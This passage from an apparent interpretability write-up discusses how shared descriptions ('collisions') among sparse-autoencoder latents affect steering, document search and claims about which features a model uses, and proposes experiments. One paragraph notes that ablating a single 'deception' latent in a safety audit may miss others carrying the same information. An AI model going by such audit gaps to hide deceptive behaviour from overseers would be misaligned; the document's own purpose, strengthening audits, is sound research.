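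Better labels may help too. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labeled latents with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. If a latent fires mostly on posts tagged "baseball", its label becomes "baseball". For some sites, steering with these latents scored close to LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. Random latents with Neuronpedia's descriptions did much worse.

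However, part of the improvement comes from selecting latents that match a tag closely. These steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia descriptions. The comparison with Neuronpedia also involved different dictionaries. The labeling method also allows several latents to share the label "baseball", so the study is evidence for accurate labels but not for distinct ones.

### Finding a concept or finding one latent

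Shared descriptions do little harm when the goal is to find every latent for a concept. If 101 latents have the description "plural nouns", a user who searches for plural nouns gets all 101 at the top of the results. More specific descriptions could make this search worse, because "nouns directly after a number" matches "plural nouns" less closely.

Finding one particular latent is much harder. If its description matches $n$ latents equally well and the search lists them in random order, the latent's average position is $(n+1)/2$, or 51 for a cluster of 101. This matters to someone who is trying to reproduce a result from a paper that identifies a latent only by its description, or who wants a latent that fires on months in court filings but not in dates of birth.

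*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* shows how collisions affect a real search tool. The toolkit runs documents through Llama 3.3 70B and records the strongest firing of each latent anywhere in each document. It uses a dictionary of 65,536 latents from the company Goodfire, 61,521 of which have descriptions. To search for a property such as "model stuck in repetitive loop", it finds latents with similar descriptions, optionally has a language model rank them again, and scores each document as

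$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{i \in R} w_i\,v_i(t)$$

Here $R$ is the set of relevant latents, $v_i(t)$ is latent $i$'s highest activation in document $t$, and $w_i$ is the latent's weight. The top results are documents, so the user doesn't have to choose a single latent.

The researchers tested the toolkit on six collections of 10,000 texts each, with 30 to 50 queries per collection. It generally matched or outperformed ordinary embedding search. For the query about repetitive loops, embedding search returned a document about loops, while the toolkit returned one that kept repeating "de la peur et". One latent's description matched this query almost exactly.

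Adding up many latents makes most collisions harmless. If two latents with the description "names of months" fire on different kinds of documents, a search for documents that mention months benefits from both. But in a search for "court filings that mention a month", both latents get the same weight because their descriptions are equally similar to the query. Months in dates of birth then raise a document's score as much as months in court filings do. The descriptions of the month latents can't correct this, though another latent about legal text may.

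Collisions can also crowd out other latents when a tool uses only a fixed number of them. When grouping documents by a chosen property, the toolkit sometimes keeps only the 100 latents whose descriptions best match a phrase. If 101 latents had that exact phrase as their description, they would fill all 100 places, and one of them would be left out arbitrarily. Even without a cutoff, a topic with many latents can have too much influence. The researchers suggest that a dictionary with many more latents for sadness than for surprise might separate kinds of sadness better than it separates sadness from surprise.

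To find surprising correlations in a collection, the toolkit searches for pairs of latents that often fire in the same documents but have dissimilar descriptions, because a correlation between "dog" and "pet" is not interesting. This filter hides any correlation between two latents that share a description but fire on different things. It could also make the opposite error and present two near-copies as a surprising correlation if their descriptions are worded differently.

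When the researchers relabeled all the latents, search improved on collections similar to the texts they had used for relabeling. This suggests that better descriptions help, but the new descriptions came from different texts and a different prompt. The researchers also did not measure collisions, so the improvement may have come entirely from more accurate descriptions rather than from fewer collisions.

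### What does "the model uses a 'plural nouns' latent" mean?

Researchers often use descriptions to report which latents a model uses for a task. McCann argues that the claim "the model uses a [label] feature to do X" means only that the model uses one of the latents with that label. In the corpus of human descriptions, a "plural nouns" feature could be any of 101 latents.

This is right when a claim gives only the description, though "one of" should be "at least one of". Solinsky and Pakhomov found eight plural-noun latents with overlapping effects on the same verbs, so a model may well use several members of a cluster. Naming the layer and component also helps, because each site has only about six of the 101 latents on average.

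McCann's reading doesn't apply when the claim gives the latent's index number along with the model and dictionary. The index identifies the latent even if its description is vague or changes later. Showing that the model uses the latent still requires an intervention, such as removing the latent and measuring the change in the output. *Sparse Feature Circuits* selects latents by their effect on the model's answers, so its main results would hold even if every latent had the same description.

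Related descriptions also don't show that one latent affects another. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* points out that similar decoder directions don't show that a latent in one layer causes a latent in a later layer to fire. Two earlier latents can also jointly activate a later one even if neither resembles it. A chain of latents described as "plural nouns", "plural subjects" and "promotes plural verbs" may look like a convincing circuit, but only interventions can show that the first affects the second.

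| Claim about a model | Does it survive a collision? |
|---|---|
| "A 'plural nouns' latent controls verb agreement", with no index or test | No. Readers can't tell which latent to check. |
| The same claim, with an index and the effect of removing the latent | Yes. The description is only a comment on the result. |
| "These 12 'plural nouns' latents control verb agreement", with their indices and the effect of removing them together | Yes, for the group. It doesn't show which members matter. |
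| "Removing a 'plural nouns' latent had no effect, so the model doesn't use noun number" | No, even with an index. Other latents may carry the same information. |

The last row is especially important for safety audits. Suppose an auditor finds a latent described as "deception", removes it, and sees no change in the model's behavior. Other latents with the same description could still be active, so the auditor would need to remove the whole cluster. Even that might not be enough, because latents with different descriptions can have the same effect.

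Claims about text are less vulnerable to collisions. When the toolkit compares two models' responses, it picks out latents that fire more often on one model's text, and a language model merges overlapping descriptions into at most ten hypotheses. A judge then checks each hypothesis against the responses, so the finding doesn't depend on which latent led to it. The researchers used this method to find that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than other leading models of the time.

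### Would more distinct descriptions help?

No study seems to have shown that making descriptions more distinct improves steering or search. The results from Jørgensen and Hansen and from the toolkit come closest, but both involved other changes besides more distinct descriptions.

To test steering, an experiment could take five latents from each of 100 collision clusters in one dictionary. Researchers would steer with each latent separately on 30 prompts at four strengths, generating 60,000 texts. If the effects of the latents in a cluster differed no more than the effects of a single latent differ across repeated tests, choosing between them would hardly matter, and better descriptions could help only in clusters where the effects differed more.

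For those clusters, a language model would receive a specific goal, such as "write rejection letters", and choose a latent from its description. The researchers could compare four conditions:

- the original shared descriptions, which force a random choice
- paraphrases of the originals that add no information
- new descriptions from neighbor-aware prompting
- the same new descriptions with each latent's effect on the output added

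A useful measure is how much of the possible improvement the choice achieves:

$$g = \frac{S_{chosen} - S_{random}}{S_{best} - S_{random}}$$

The three values of $S$ are the steering scores of the chosen latent, a random member of the cluster and the best member. If they are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, choosing by description achieves half of the possible improvement over a random pick. The researchers should identify the best latent on one half of the prompts and score it on the other half, because the top result in any noisy test is partly luck. They should also try choosing by output score, which takes a single run of the model. If that picks the best latent more reliably than any description does, rewriting the descriptions would be a poor way to improve steering.

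A search experiment needs two tasks, because more distinct descriptions may help with one and hurt the other. In the first, the searcher sees texts on which a hidden latent fires and writes a query to find that latent in the whole dictionary. The score is the latent's position in the results. In the second, the searcher tries to find every latent for a broad concept such as "plural nouns", and the score is the share of those latents that appear in the results. Storing a short label alongside a more specific sentence might work well for both tasks.
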